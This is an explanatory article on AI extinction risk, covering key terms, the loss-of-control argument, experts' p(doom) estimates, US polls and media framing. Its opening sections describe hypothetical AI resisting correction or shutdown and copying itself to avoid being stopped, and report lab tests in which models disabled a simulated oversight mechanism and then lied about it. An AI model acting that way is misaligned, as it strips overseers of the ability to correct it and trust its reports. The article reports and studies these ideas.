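# Public Opinion and Media Framing of AI Extinction Risk, and the Conservative Warnings of 2025

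## What AI extinction risk means and how the warning reached the public

AI extinction risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence causes the death of all humans. The worry is about as old as computing, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) traces it to Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener, who all suggested that machines might escape human control. For decades it was mostly a subject for specialists. In 2023 the heads of several leading AI companies signed a public warning about it, and in 2025 conservative commentators in the United States, including Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, took the warning to their audiences. By September 2026, after a researcher publicly resigned from the AI company Anthropic, the Axios article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) was describing extinction as a gut-level question for lawmakers, investors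 and millions of ordinary people.

### The terms

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) found that both critics and proponents of the case for AI existential risk use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" interchangeably. The differences between these terms matter a good deal in polls.

Extinction risk covers a single outcome, in which nobody is left alive. A virus that someone designed with an AI system's help, and that killed everyone, would be an example. Existential risk is wider: it also takes in outcomes where people survive but humanity's prospects are gone for good, such as a world that machines run permanently and in which no human can overrule them. (Swoboda and colleagues would rather keep "existential" for extinction alone, since that is what most of the public argument is about.)

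Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds human ability at almost every mental task, a definition that goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system that outdid the best chemists, lawyers and military planners at their own jobs would qualify, but a chess program that beats every grandmaster does not, because it can only play chess.

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. For example, a program might copy itself onto computers in dozens of countries and restart wherever someone shuts it down. Bengio and colleagues also count cases where people could regain control, but only at extreme cost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. Extinction could also happen without any loss of control, if a person used an obedient AI system to build a weapon that kills everyone.

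The last term, p(doom), is short for "probability of doom" and means a person's estimate of how likely AI is to lead to catastrophe, usually extinction. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten has a p(doom) of 10%.

### The loss-of-control argument

Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, separate two routes to extinction. One runs through accidents and misuse, with biological weapons the main fear. The other gets more attention in the literature and concerns AI systems whose goals conflict with human interests. Reduced to plain steps, the argument for it goes like this:

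1. Nobody knows how to specify exactly what they want an AI system to do. King Midas got what he asked for, and then could not eat.
2. Whatever its final goal, a capable system will find certain intermediate goals useful: staying switched on, gathering resources, keeping its goal unchanged. Researchers call this instrumental convergence.
3. An AI system that can improve AI systems may pass human ability quickly, because each improvement helps with the next.
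4. When people notice that the system is not doing what they meant and try to correct it, it resists, since correction would stop it from reaching its goal.
5. By then it plans, persuades and finds weaknesses better than people do, so they cannot regain control.

The steps in this list don't include any deaths, so getting from loss of control to extinction requires a further claim. Bostrom illustrated it with a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make paper clips. The system takes resources from everything else, people try to stop it, and it comes to treat them as a threat.

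Published critics most often reject the idea that an AI system would acquire drives such as self-preservation. Yann LeCun, the former chief AI scientist at Meta, argues that humans want resources and influence because they evolved to, and that engineers have no reason to build the same wants into a machine. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) includes his argument in its catalogue of objections. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, doubts that a superintelligent system would be indifferent to human values.

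Defenders reply that the argument doesn't depend on such an instinct. Being switched off would prevent a system from completing almost any task, so the task itself gives it a reason to avoid being switched off. A commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025), falls between the two camps. It describes AI systems as tools without purposes of their own, accepts that a badly specified task could still produce dangerous subgoals, and concludes that present harms deserve most of the attention for now.

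Whether trained systems will pursue tasks that single-mindedly outside a thought experiment remains in dispute. Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory tests in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. These results are some evidence for the argument, though the instruction more or less encouraged the behaviour.

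AI specialists more broadly doubt several different steps in the argument for extinction risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them. Of these, 37% agreed that future AI systems will be tools without their own goals, 35% that people can always turn off a system that behaves badly, and 42% that AI able to outperform humans is too far away to be worth worrying about. That last objection has probably weakened the most since then, given the advances in autonomy and in AI-assisted AI research that Axios described in September 2026. Field also found that the least worried respondents knew the least about concepts such as instrumental convergence. This may mean that knowledge causes worry, or only that worried people read up on the subject. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, so the percentages are rough.

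Experts disagree about more than minor details. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to three open questions: how capable AI systems will become, whether they will tend to use their capabilities against human control, and whether people will deploy them where they have the opportunity to do so. In February 2026, the group judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at the level needed for loss of control.

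### Published estimates

People who quote figures for p(doom) are often estimating the probability of different events. Scribner (2026) notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A 2025 treaty proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, collects several older estimates.

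| Who | When | Estimate | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, Turing Award winner | 2023 | 20% | AI "turns out catastrophic" | *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | Axios |
| Geoffrey Hinton, Nobel laureate | August 2026 | 10–20% | Usually reported as human extinction | Scribner |
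| Evan Hubinger, safety researcher at Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade | Axios |

The full range of estimates is wider. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of doom at 99.99%, according to Scribner, whereas LeCun considers doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

Hinton told CNN that people who offer these numbers are making "a wild guess". The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, explains why the numbers make poor forecasts. A good forecast specifies a measurable event and a deadline, and somebody later checks it, but nobody would be left to check a forecast of extinction that came true. Harford points to a project that forecasts smaller AI disasters, which people could observe. Its AI forecasters estimate a chance of under 5% that AI will kill roughly a billion people by 2050.

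In a 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability that AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The question therefore covers existential risk, not just extinction. The median answer from 1,321 researchers was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%, so the median does not reflect a consensus.

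Grace and colleagues asked another 661 researchers how likely the same outcome was to result specifically from human inability to control AI. Their median answer was 10%, twice as high as for the broader question. This is odd because loss of control is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophe from that cause cannot be more likely than one from AI overall. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual was inconsistent, but the result suggests that wording can change estimates substantially, even among specialists.

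### From specialists to a mass audience

Three publications did much of the work of carrying the claim to the public, and they made quite different requests.

The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn helped to found, published the first letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), in March 2023. Its signatories called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. They also called for safety protocols audited by outside experts, new regulators, and liability for harm that AI causes. The letter does not use the word "extinction", but it raises the risks of propaganda, lost jobs, and finally "loss of control of our civilization".

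Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among more than 1,100 early signatories, and the total later passed 31,000. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented when Fortune (2023) covered the letter, and the labs did not pause. The institute soon clarified in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not seeking a ban on all AI research or on products already in use.

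In May 2023 Hinton announced that he was leaving Google, saying he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit led by the researcher Dan Hendrycks, released a 22-word statement that the world should treat reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority, along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. The statement did not call for a pause or a regulator and set no deadline, which probably made it easier to sign. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists Hinton, Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Amodei among the signatories. Meta's leaders did not sign.

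The organisers wanted legitimacy more than any particular law. *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the web forum LessWrong, expressed the hope of moving the subject "further into the overton window", meaning the range of ideas people can voice in public without seeming absurd. News reports focused on the technology executives who had signed, and some commentators suspected a publicity exercise or an attempt to shape regulation in the companies' favour. Governments took up AI safety at international meetings in 2023 and 2024, but by the Paris summit of 2025, according to Brookings, they had moved away from existential risk.

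The third publication was a book for general readers, released in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for longer than almost anyone, and they had grown very pessimistic. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, recalls that on April Fool's Day 2022 Yudkowsky announced, ostensibly as a joke, that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argue that sufficiently capable AI systems will develop goals that conflict with humanity's, and that humanity would lose the conflict badly. They want an international agreement to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere. On the book's website, in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, they add that even a 5% chance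 of killing everyone would more than justify shutting down the whole field.

The bluntness was deliberate. According to a review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, other campaigners think a moderate tone preserves access to government and industry, while MIRI believes the public is tired of careful messaging and might respond to an unambiguous case. The approach worked commercially, with the book reaching the New York Times bestseller list, and the New Yorker and the Guardian each named it among the best of the year. Reviewers were more divided. Transformer's *Book Review* said it should be a wake-up call but found it a chore to read, and Kraus considered the central questions still open. Kaste's (2025) NPR report, *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, used a usually hostile label for people who think AI catastrophe likely, and its reading list included a rebuttal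 from the Atlantic. In October 2025, a month after the book appeared, the Future of Life Institute released its own call for a prohibition on superintelligence.

### The groups in the dispute

AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta build these systems, and some of their leaders also warn about them. The AI safety movement consists of researchers, nonprofits and donors who work to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. It overlaps with the companies. Hubinger, for example, leads a safety team at Anthropic. Critics who focus on AI's present-day harms, such as the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, object that talk of extinction distracts from misinformation, biased systems and the erosion of privacy.

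American conservatives fall on both sides. The populist right, which includes Bannon, distrusts large corporations and elites and wants the state to restrain AI companies. The pro-acceleration right consists of investors, officials and writers who want AI built quickly under light regulation. One of them, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, has put p(doom) at zero.

Most of the evidence on public reaction to these warnings is American. The best-known AI companies are based in the United States, as are the nonprofits behind the 2023 statement and the 2025 book, and American pollsters and news organisations have followed the question closely. The split among conservatives is also tied to American party politics and the Trump administration, so findings about it may not apply to other countries.

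## What polls on AI extinction measure

Three American polls from 2026 give figures on AI extinction that seem to contradict each other. In May and June, 27% of voters said AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, according to Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) in the online magazine The Argument. In mid-September, 63% of adults in a Politico poll said the risk was at least moderate, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). At the end of that month, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) put the share concerned about AI threatening human survival at 73%. Only 6% of voters in The Argument's poll counted AI among their top two issues.

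These pollsters measured three things. Concern is how worried people say they are when asked about the subject. Perceived probability is how likely they think the outcome is. Priority, which political scientists call salience, is how high they rank AI against other issues, such as the cost of living.

News reports often substitute one measure for another. Politico's 63% measures perceived probability, but Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) presented it as fear, and Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026) presented it as terror. People who call a risk moderate may not be frightened of it, just as many smokers know the odds of lung cancer without losing sleep over them.

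### Concern

The longest series on concern comes from the online pollster YouGov. It started on 3 April 2023, shortly after the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a pause, with *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023). YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth", and 46% were very (19%) or somewhat (27%) concerned.

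After criticism on social media and in the press, YouGov checked whether earlier questions in the survey had pushed people towards this answer. One had asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence, and another had quoted the letter's warning of "profound risks to society and humanity". A few days later, YouGov surveyed another 1,000 citizens with the questions in a different order. People first answered questions about humanity ending from any cause. They then saw AI as one of nine possible causes, could say that it was impossible (10% did), and were asked about the proposed pause only afterwards. The result was 46% again, so the order of the questions can't have mattered much.

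In the second survey, AI ranked fifth of the nine causes. Two-thirds of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about nuclear weapons ending humanity, and the same share about a world war, followed by 53% for a pandemic and 52% for climate change. An alien invasion came last, at a quarter. One in ten respondents were concerned about all nine causes, so some of the 46% for AI probably reflects a readiness to call any catastrophe concerning once a pollster has mentioned it.

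Naming a cause also seems to raise concern. Before the survey mentioned any causes, 43% were concerned about the end of the human race, compared with the 66% who were concerned that nuclear weapons would cause it. These figures are hard to reconcile, because anyone who worries that nuclear weapons will end the human race has reason to worry about the human race ending. YouGov calls this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a specific story more likely than the general event that contains it. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* may show a slight version of the same effect. In it, 41% were concerned that "a technology" would end the human race. Recent figures for AI, which is itself a technology, are a few points higher, though chance could explain so small a gap.

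YouGov repeated the question in November 2023 and continued the series in YouGov (2025) and YouGov (2026). The December 2024 figure comes from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*, whose wording and sample size match YouGov's.

| Date | Sample | Very concerned | Somewhat concerned | Total | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 adults | 19% | 27% | 46% | YouGov |
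| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 citizens | 18% | 28% | 46% | YouGov |
| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 adults | 18% | 25% | 43% | YouGov |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 adults | – | – | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| March 2025 | About 1,100 citizens | – | – | 37% | YouGov |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 citizens | 16% | 27% | 43% | YouGov |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 citizens | 18% | 27% | 45% | YouGov |

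Concern fell by ten points between April 2023 and the end of 2024, and by the spring of 2026 it had returned to its April 2023 level. An article could therefore truthfully report either a sharp rise since March 2025 or no change since April 2023. The small samples also add some noise. YouGov (2025) gives a margin of error of four points for its March 2025 survey on AI, and the June survey had about the same. The margin of error for the difference between two such polls is nearly six points, and the rise from 37% to 43% only just exceeds that margin.

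The figures also move with people's general opinion of AI. In December 2024, when concern about extinction was at 36%, YouGov found that 34% of Americans expected AI's effects on society to be negative. That share was 47% in June 2025 and 46% in April 2026. Gallup (2026) found a similar turn later, with attitudes to AI improving for two years and then cooling in 2026. So the extinction question may partly measure how people feel about AI in general, including its effects on their jobs and their children's schools. By September 2026, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about extinction had risen well above its 2023 level among liberals but not among conservatives.

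Quinnipiac's 73% is much higher than any figure in the YouGov series. Quinnipiac asked about the danger that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", and 38% said they were very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned, 14% not so concerned and 11% not concerned at all. Part of the difference must come from the wording, because YouGov asks about AI causing the end of the human race, and something can threaten human survival without killing anyone.

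The polls also differ in whether they offer a "not sure" option. YouGov does, and 18% chose it in April 2026. Quinnipiac's four answers don't include one, and only about 2% gave no answer. Among people who gave an opinion, 55% were concerned in YouGov's poll and 74% in Quinnipiac's, which shrinks the gap from 28 points to roughly 20. The rest could come from the wording, the use of telephone interviews, or the prominent warnings about AI that month, but the two polls aren't enough to separate these explanations.

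A later poll gives another reason for caution about the 73%. In March 2026, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI in general. Eighty percent were concerned, including 38% who were very concerned, the same share that was very concerned about human survival in September. Some respondents to each poll may well have been expressing the same general unease.

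Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, objected to the word "concerned" because it could mean that someone thinks extinction is probable, thinks it would be terrible, or feels anxious about it. To measure anxiety, the organisation asked 2,444 adults in April 2023 how much they worried in their daily lives about the negative effects of AI. It estimated that 72% worried little or not at all, 21% a fair amount, and less than 10% a lot or more. The question covered all harms from AI, not just extinction. Yet when YouGov asked in the same month, nearly half of Americans said they were concerned about AI ending the human race.

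### Perceived probability

Questions about probability avoid the ambiguity of "concerned" but bring two problems of their own: the deadline and the scale.

Rethink Priorities estimated from its April 2023 poll that 9% of adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, and 22% within fifty. For both periods, most people thought it only slightly likely or not at all likely. YouGov's second survey that month set no deadline, and 44% of respondents called extinction from AI at least somewhat likely. Without a deadline, respondents might have been considering a period much longer than fifty years.

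The answer options also differed. The Rethink Priorities poll offered "slightly likely" below "moderately likely", so people who saw a slight chance of extinction had a suitable answer. In YouGov's poll, the mildest answer on the likely side was "somewhat likely". Together, the deadline and the answer options may account for most of the gap between 9% and 44%, since opinion can hardly have changed that much in a few weeks.

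Rethink Priorities also asked people to pick the single most likely cause of human extinction from a short list. Nuclear war came first with 42%. Only 4% chose AI, fewer than chose any other specific cause, including an asteroid impact and a pandemic. This is compatible with the 22%, since people could pick only one cause even if they thought several were moderately likely.

In 2026 Jain reported that 27% of 3,008 registered voters polled by The Argument between 29 May and 3 June thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction. The gap between this and YouGov's 44% three years earlier is more likely to reflect different answer options than a large change in opinion, because many people who would choose "somewhat likely" on a scale would not agree to a plain "likely".

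Politico's poll used a lower threshold, so its 63% includes people who called the risk moderate. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online on 13–15 September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. According to The Express Tribune, the 63% consists of 17% who said it was "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% who called the risk "significant" and 26% who called it moderate. Landymore reports that another 22% thought there was a very small risk or none, which leaves about 15% who gave some other answer or no answer.

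Someone may be almost certain that AI could destroy humanity and still think it probably won't, so the 17% figure doesn't measure how many people expect to die. "Destroy humanity" is also looser than "extinct", and some respondents may have had existential risks other than extinction in mind.

The Argument's 27% and Politico's 63% are closer than they seem, because most of the difference comes from the quarter of Americans who called the risk moderate in Politico's poll. Without that group, 37% of adults saw extinction as a significant risk or almost certain, including 17% who saw it as almost certain. The Argument's 27% lies between those two figures, about where one would expect people who call extinction "likely" to be.

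### How 27%, 63% and 73% can all be true

Imagine a nurse who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will eventually wipe out humanity. The Argument's pollster asks her whether this is likely, and she says no, because she thinks there is an 80% chance it won't happen. Politico's pollster asks her to grade the risk, and she calls it moderate. Quinnipiac's pollster asks how concerned she is that AI could threaten human survival, and she says she is very concerned, because 20% is a high risk when everyone's life is at stake. When asked which issues matter most to her, she names hospital staffing and rent.

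The nurse has held the same belief throughout. One poll has counted her among the people who don't think extinction likely, and two have counted her among the worried majority. A hundred people with a mixture of opinions could produce all three published figures:

| Number of people | What they believe | Call extinction likely | Call the risk at least moderate | Concerned about survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
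| 27 | AI will probably cause extinction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 36 | It probably won't, but the chance is substantial | No | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | The chance is very small, but the stakes are enormous | No | No | Yes |
| 27 | The chance is negligible, or they have no opinion | No | No | No |
| **Total saying yes** | | **27** | **63** | **73** |

The table only shows that the figures are compatible. The three pollsters interviewed different people, and The Argument sampled registered voters while the other two sampled all adults. Nearly four months also passed between the first poll and the last. Some people may have become more worried in that time, but the figures could all be accurate without anyone having changed their mind.

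### Priority

In Jain's account of The Argument's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely but did not rank AI among their top two issues. Since 27% of voters thought extinction was likely, only about 2% of voters, or roughly one in fourteen of those who thought it likely, ranked AI in their top two.

If 6% of voters ranked AI among their top two issues, and about 2% did so while thinking extinction likely, then the other 4% had different reasons, perhaps jobs or data centres. About 7% of people who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with about 5% of everyone else, and rounding to whole numbers could account for all of that difference. On this evidence, thinking extinction likely made hardly any difference to whether a voter treated AI as a leading political issue.

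Jain and colleagues at the magazine say this is because voters don't see the danger in their own lives, so it stays theoretical. The writers think a crisis could change this quickly, and compare it to the overturning of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights. Polls beforehand showed that ending it would be unpopular, but not how badly doing so would hurt Republicans in 2022.

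The Argument's figures fit several other explanations about equally well. A list of two issues is short, and AI could be third on many people's lists. Those who call extinction likely may expect it long after they are dead, and they may think their vote can't do anything about it. Some may never have thought about the question before a pollster asked it. Rethink Priorities warned that surveys on so unfamiliar a subject can collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people make up on the spot and don't hold with any conviction.

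Extinction also ranks fairly low among worries about AI itself. In April 2026, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about each of fifteen possible consequences of AI. The spread of misleading fake video and audio came first, with 63% very concerned, followed by a decline in human oversight of decisions (57%), political propaganda (56%) and the loss of privacy (54%). The replacement of human jobs stood at 45%, and the reinforcement of social biases came last at 37%. When YouGov asked separately about the end of the human race, 18% were very concerned, about half the share for the lowest item on the list.

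A study for the website Clearer Thinking, which collected its American data in October 2025, produced a similar ranking. Travis M. reports that out of 16 worries about AI, people rated misinformation, scams and authoritarian control clearly highest, and most of the others were close together below them. The study also found that 55% were highly concerned about AI's effects on society and only 2.4% were more worried for themselves than for society. This fits the idea that people see AI as a problem for the country but not yet for their own household.

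Human oversight, which scored high in YouGov's list, is the item closest to loss of control, but it is a much broader idea. For example, a bank that lets software decide who gets a mortgage has reduced human oversight, though people don't see that as an extinction risk.

To learn which issues people give priority, a pollster has to make them choose between issues. Questions about how important each issue is do not do this. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (October 2026) reported a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. People could call every item on the list important, because rating one highly did not require them to rate another lower.

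One person can combine these answers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whom the Associated Press interviewed for the same article, brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill almost everybody, and said that people relate to it. But his main worry about AI was the loss of jobs, including his own, and he said he could do nothing to control the technology.

### Samples, prompts and sponsors

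Most of these surveys took place online, and the way pollsters find online respondents could affect the results. YouGov draws its samples from a panel of people who have signed up to answer surveys, then selects and weights respondents to match the population on traits such as age, education and past vote. But people who join may still differ from those who don't in ways the weighting doesn't correct.

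Experience with AI is one plausible example. In April 2023, YouGov found that 63% of people who used AI tools somewhat or very often were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of people who never used them. A panel with too many keen internet users might therefore overstate concern. But Quinnipiac, which calls random phone numbers and so reaches people who would never join a panel, found more concern than YouGov did. If online panels do inflate the figures, the effect is probably smaller than that of question wording.

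Polls on AI regulation support the same conclusion. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 65% of 1,330 citizens interviewed in February and March thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. The center's panel is probability-based, meaning that the organisers invite people at random instead of relying on volunteers. A Quinnipiac University telephone poll in March found that 74% thought the government was not doing enough, and 75% of respondents in YouGov's volunteer panel wanted more regulation. The three polls used different kinds of sample and different wordings, but their results were within ten points of each other.

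People may also hide their real views to avoid looking foolish. Rethink Priorities tried to test for this in 2023 by asking respondents to estimate what share of Americans thought extinction from AI was at least moderately likely within ten years, since someone embarrassed to admit a belief may still attribute it to others. The median guess was 13% and the average 18%, while 9% said they believed it themselves. The gap could mean that a few people were hiding their view, or only that people are bad at guessing what others think.

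How a pollster describes AI just before asking about it can change the answers a good deal. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves", and only 9% of adults expected it to do more good than harm. Rethink Priorities asked a similar question three months later without that description, and 48% expected more good than harm. Rethink Priorities was not sure why the results differed so much. Its question offered more answer options for degrees of good and harm, and Monmouth's sample was smaller, but Monmouth's description may well have made people think of hostile machines.

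A question can also suggest dangers to respondents. The advocacy group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) asked whether AI could be used in dangerous ways in the next few years, "for instance" by developing biological or nuclear weapons or by blackmailing users. Of those surveyed, 63% said yes, 17% said no and 20% were unsure. The 63% matches Politico's figure but measures something quite different, because anyone who thinks a chatbot might blackmail somebody has to answer yes.

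Several other polls on the subject come from organisations with a stake in it. Bryson Gillette, a communications firm, surveyed 2,000 adults for Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence that October. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) drew on nearly 4,000 likely voters in eight states, and the institute says part of its work is to educate policymakers and the public about AI. Such polls can have samples as good as anyone else's, but the sponsor chooses the questions and which results to headline, so the wording needs a closer look than usual. A result is more reliable when a pollster without a position on AI has found something similar.

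### What people want done

Most Americans favoured slowing AI down well before the warnings of 2025 and 2026. In its large survey of April 2023, YouGov described the open letter and asked about a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, and 69% supported one. In the second survey, it randomly gave respondents one of three versions of the question. When the question included no arguments, 57% supported a pause and 22% opposed it. Support was 61% when the question included the letter's warnings, as in the first survey, and 60% when it also included the critics' reply.

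So the arguments made little difference. With the same wording, support was 69% in one survey and 61% in the next, a larger change than any rewording caused. Rethink Priorities used a more neutral description and offered a neutral option, and it found 51% in support, 25% opposed and 20% neutral. Support exceeded opposition in every version, though the size of the majority varied by survey.

By the autumn of 2026, the most common preference in polls that offered the option was to slow AI development. When the Quinnipiac University Poll gave people four options for what American AI companies should do, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping the development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own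 to harm people.

Politico's poll offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it. In it, 48% agreed that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31% wanted to continue for the sake of the benefits. Support for stopping was 18 points lower in Quinnipiac's poll, which included a middle option. Many people who would have preferred a slower pace presumably had to pick whichever of Politico's two options was closer to their view. Campaigners who cite the 48% as support for a ban on superintelligence would be overstating the result.

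Asking about AI's present speed avoids making people choose a policy. In the Associated Press and NORC poll that Fortune reported, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly. The 64% is reasonably close to the 77% who chose stopping or slowing down in Quinnipiac's poll. Fox News asked voters to choose between a careful approach that manages the risks and rapid progress to stay ahead of countries such as China, and 8 in 10 preferred the careful approach. That question is a fairly weak test of opinion, because few people will say they oppose being careful.

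Support is broadest for safety standards. In Quinnipiac University's September poll, 86% wanted the government to require AI companies to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. Because the question mentioned slower development, the result is more convincing than if people had heard only about the benefit. Distrust of the companies probably contributes to this support, since 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In Politico's poll, however, about half thought those leaders sincerely believed their warnings about AI killing humanity, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

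People can hold these views without accepting the loss-of-control argument. In the Quinnipiac University Poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Safety standards could help against both, as well as against fraud and faulty medical software, so the 86% includes people worried about very different dangers.

People agree less about who should make the rules. In the Fox News poll, 28% of voters chose the technology industry itself, 26% the states, 24% Congress and 11% the president. In April 2026 YouGov asked about preemption, a federal measure that blocks states from passing their own AI laws. It found that 31% were in favour, 40% were against and 30% were not sure. Only 11% had been unsure whether AI needed more regulation in general.

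## How coverage frames the danger, and the charge that extinction talk misleads

News organisations describe AI to far more people than pollsters do, and their accounts of the extinction warnings differ widely. Some reports portray the people issuing the warnings as scientists who have noticed a danger, while others portray them as a sect or as salesmen. Much of the coverage is therefore an argument about the warnings themselves. Critics accuse those who issue them of distracting the public from present harms, advertising AI companies' products and, since an attack in April 2026, inciting violence.

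### What a frame is

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that selects a problem, a cause, a judgement and a remedy. The four parts come from a 1993 article by the communication scholar Robert Entman, which researchers on AI news still cite, among them Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*

Articles on the same topic can frame it differently. Two articles might both cover a laboratory test in which an AI model disabled its oversight mechanism, but one could present the model as a threat and call for a pause, while the other could present the test as a stunt and call for better science. Articles can also frame a subject differently while sharing a slant, which is how favourable an article is to its subject. An article predicting that AI will take people's jobs and one predicting that it will kill them are both negative about AI, but a retraining scheme would help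 only with the first.

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026), about the firebombing of the home of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, shows how the parts fit together. The problem is that violence inspired by fear or dislike of AI may become more common. The main cause it discusses is the "sometimes apocalyptic tone" of the debate, for which industry figures and their critics blame each other. The judgement comes mostly from San Francisco's district attorney, Brooke Jenkins, who said that nobody should come close to losing his life over "differences of opinion". The remedy is calmer language, though the article casts doubt on whether anyone will adopt it.

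A reporter could have framed the same facts differently without writing anything false. In a plain crime story, the problem would be arson, the cause one young man, and the remedy a trial. In a story about AI safety, the attack might be a symptom of public fear that governments have failed to address, and the remedy would be regulation.

Single words can also shape how a story frames the danger. Fortune ran an Associated Press story by Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) under a headline that called the suspect an "AI doomer", which suggests a motive before the reader reaches the evidence. The Associated Press headline, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), identified him only by the accusation. Both stories called AI's risk to humanity "purported", which casts some doubt on it.

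### Six common frames

Six frames recur in coverage of AI extinction risk. The table shows each in its simplest form, though articles often mix frames or leave out part of one.

| Frame | Problem | Cause | Judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety alarm | AI could kill everyone | Companies are building systems they may not be able to control | Reckless | Slow down, regulate or stop |
| Race with China | A rival could get powerful AI first | American hesitation | Naive | Build faster |
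| Science fiction | People mistake film plots for forecasts | Films, novels and dramatic headlines | Fanciful | Explain what AI can really do |
| Religious cult | A closed group presents prophecy as research | Well-funded circles in universities and Silicon Valley | Irrational | Stop deferring to the group |
| Company marketing | Firms exaggerate the power of their products | The pursuit of investment and weak rules | Cynical | Discount the warnings |
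| Distraction | Present harms go untreated | Attention to a speculative future | Irresponsible | Deal with present harms first |

The best-known example of the safety alarm is the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, which compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026) mentions that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning to the European Parliament later that year. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester summary of research on three newspapers, reports that all three also commonly likened AI to nuclear weapons or to the effects of climate change.

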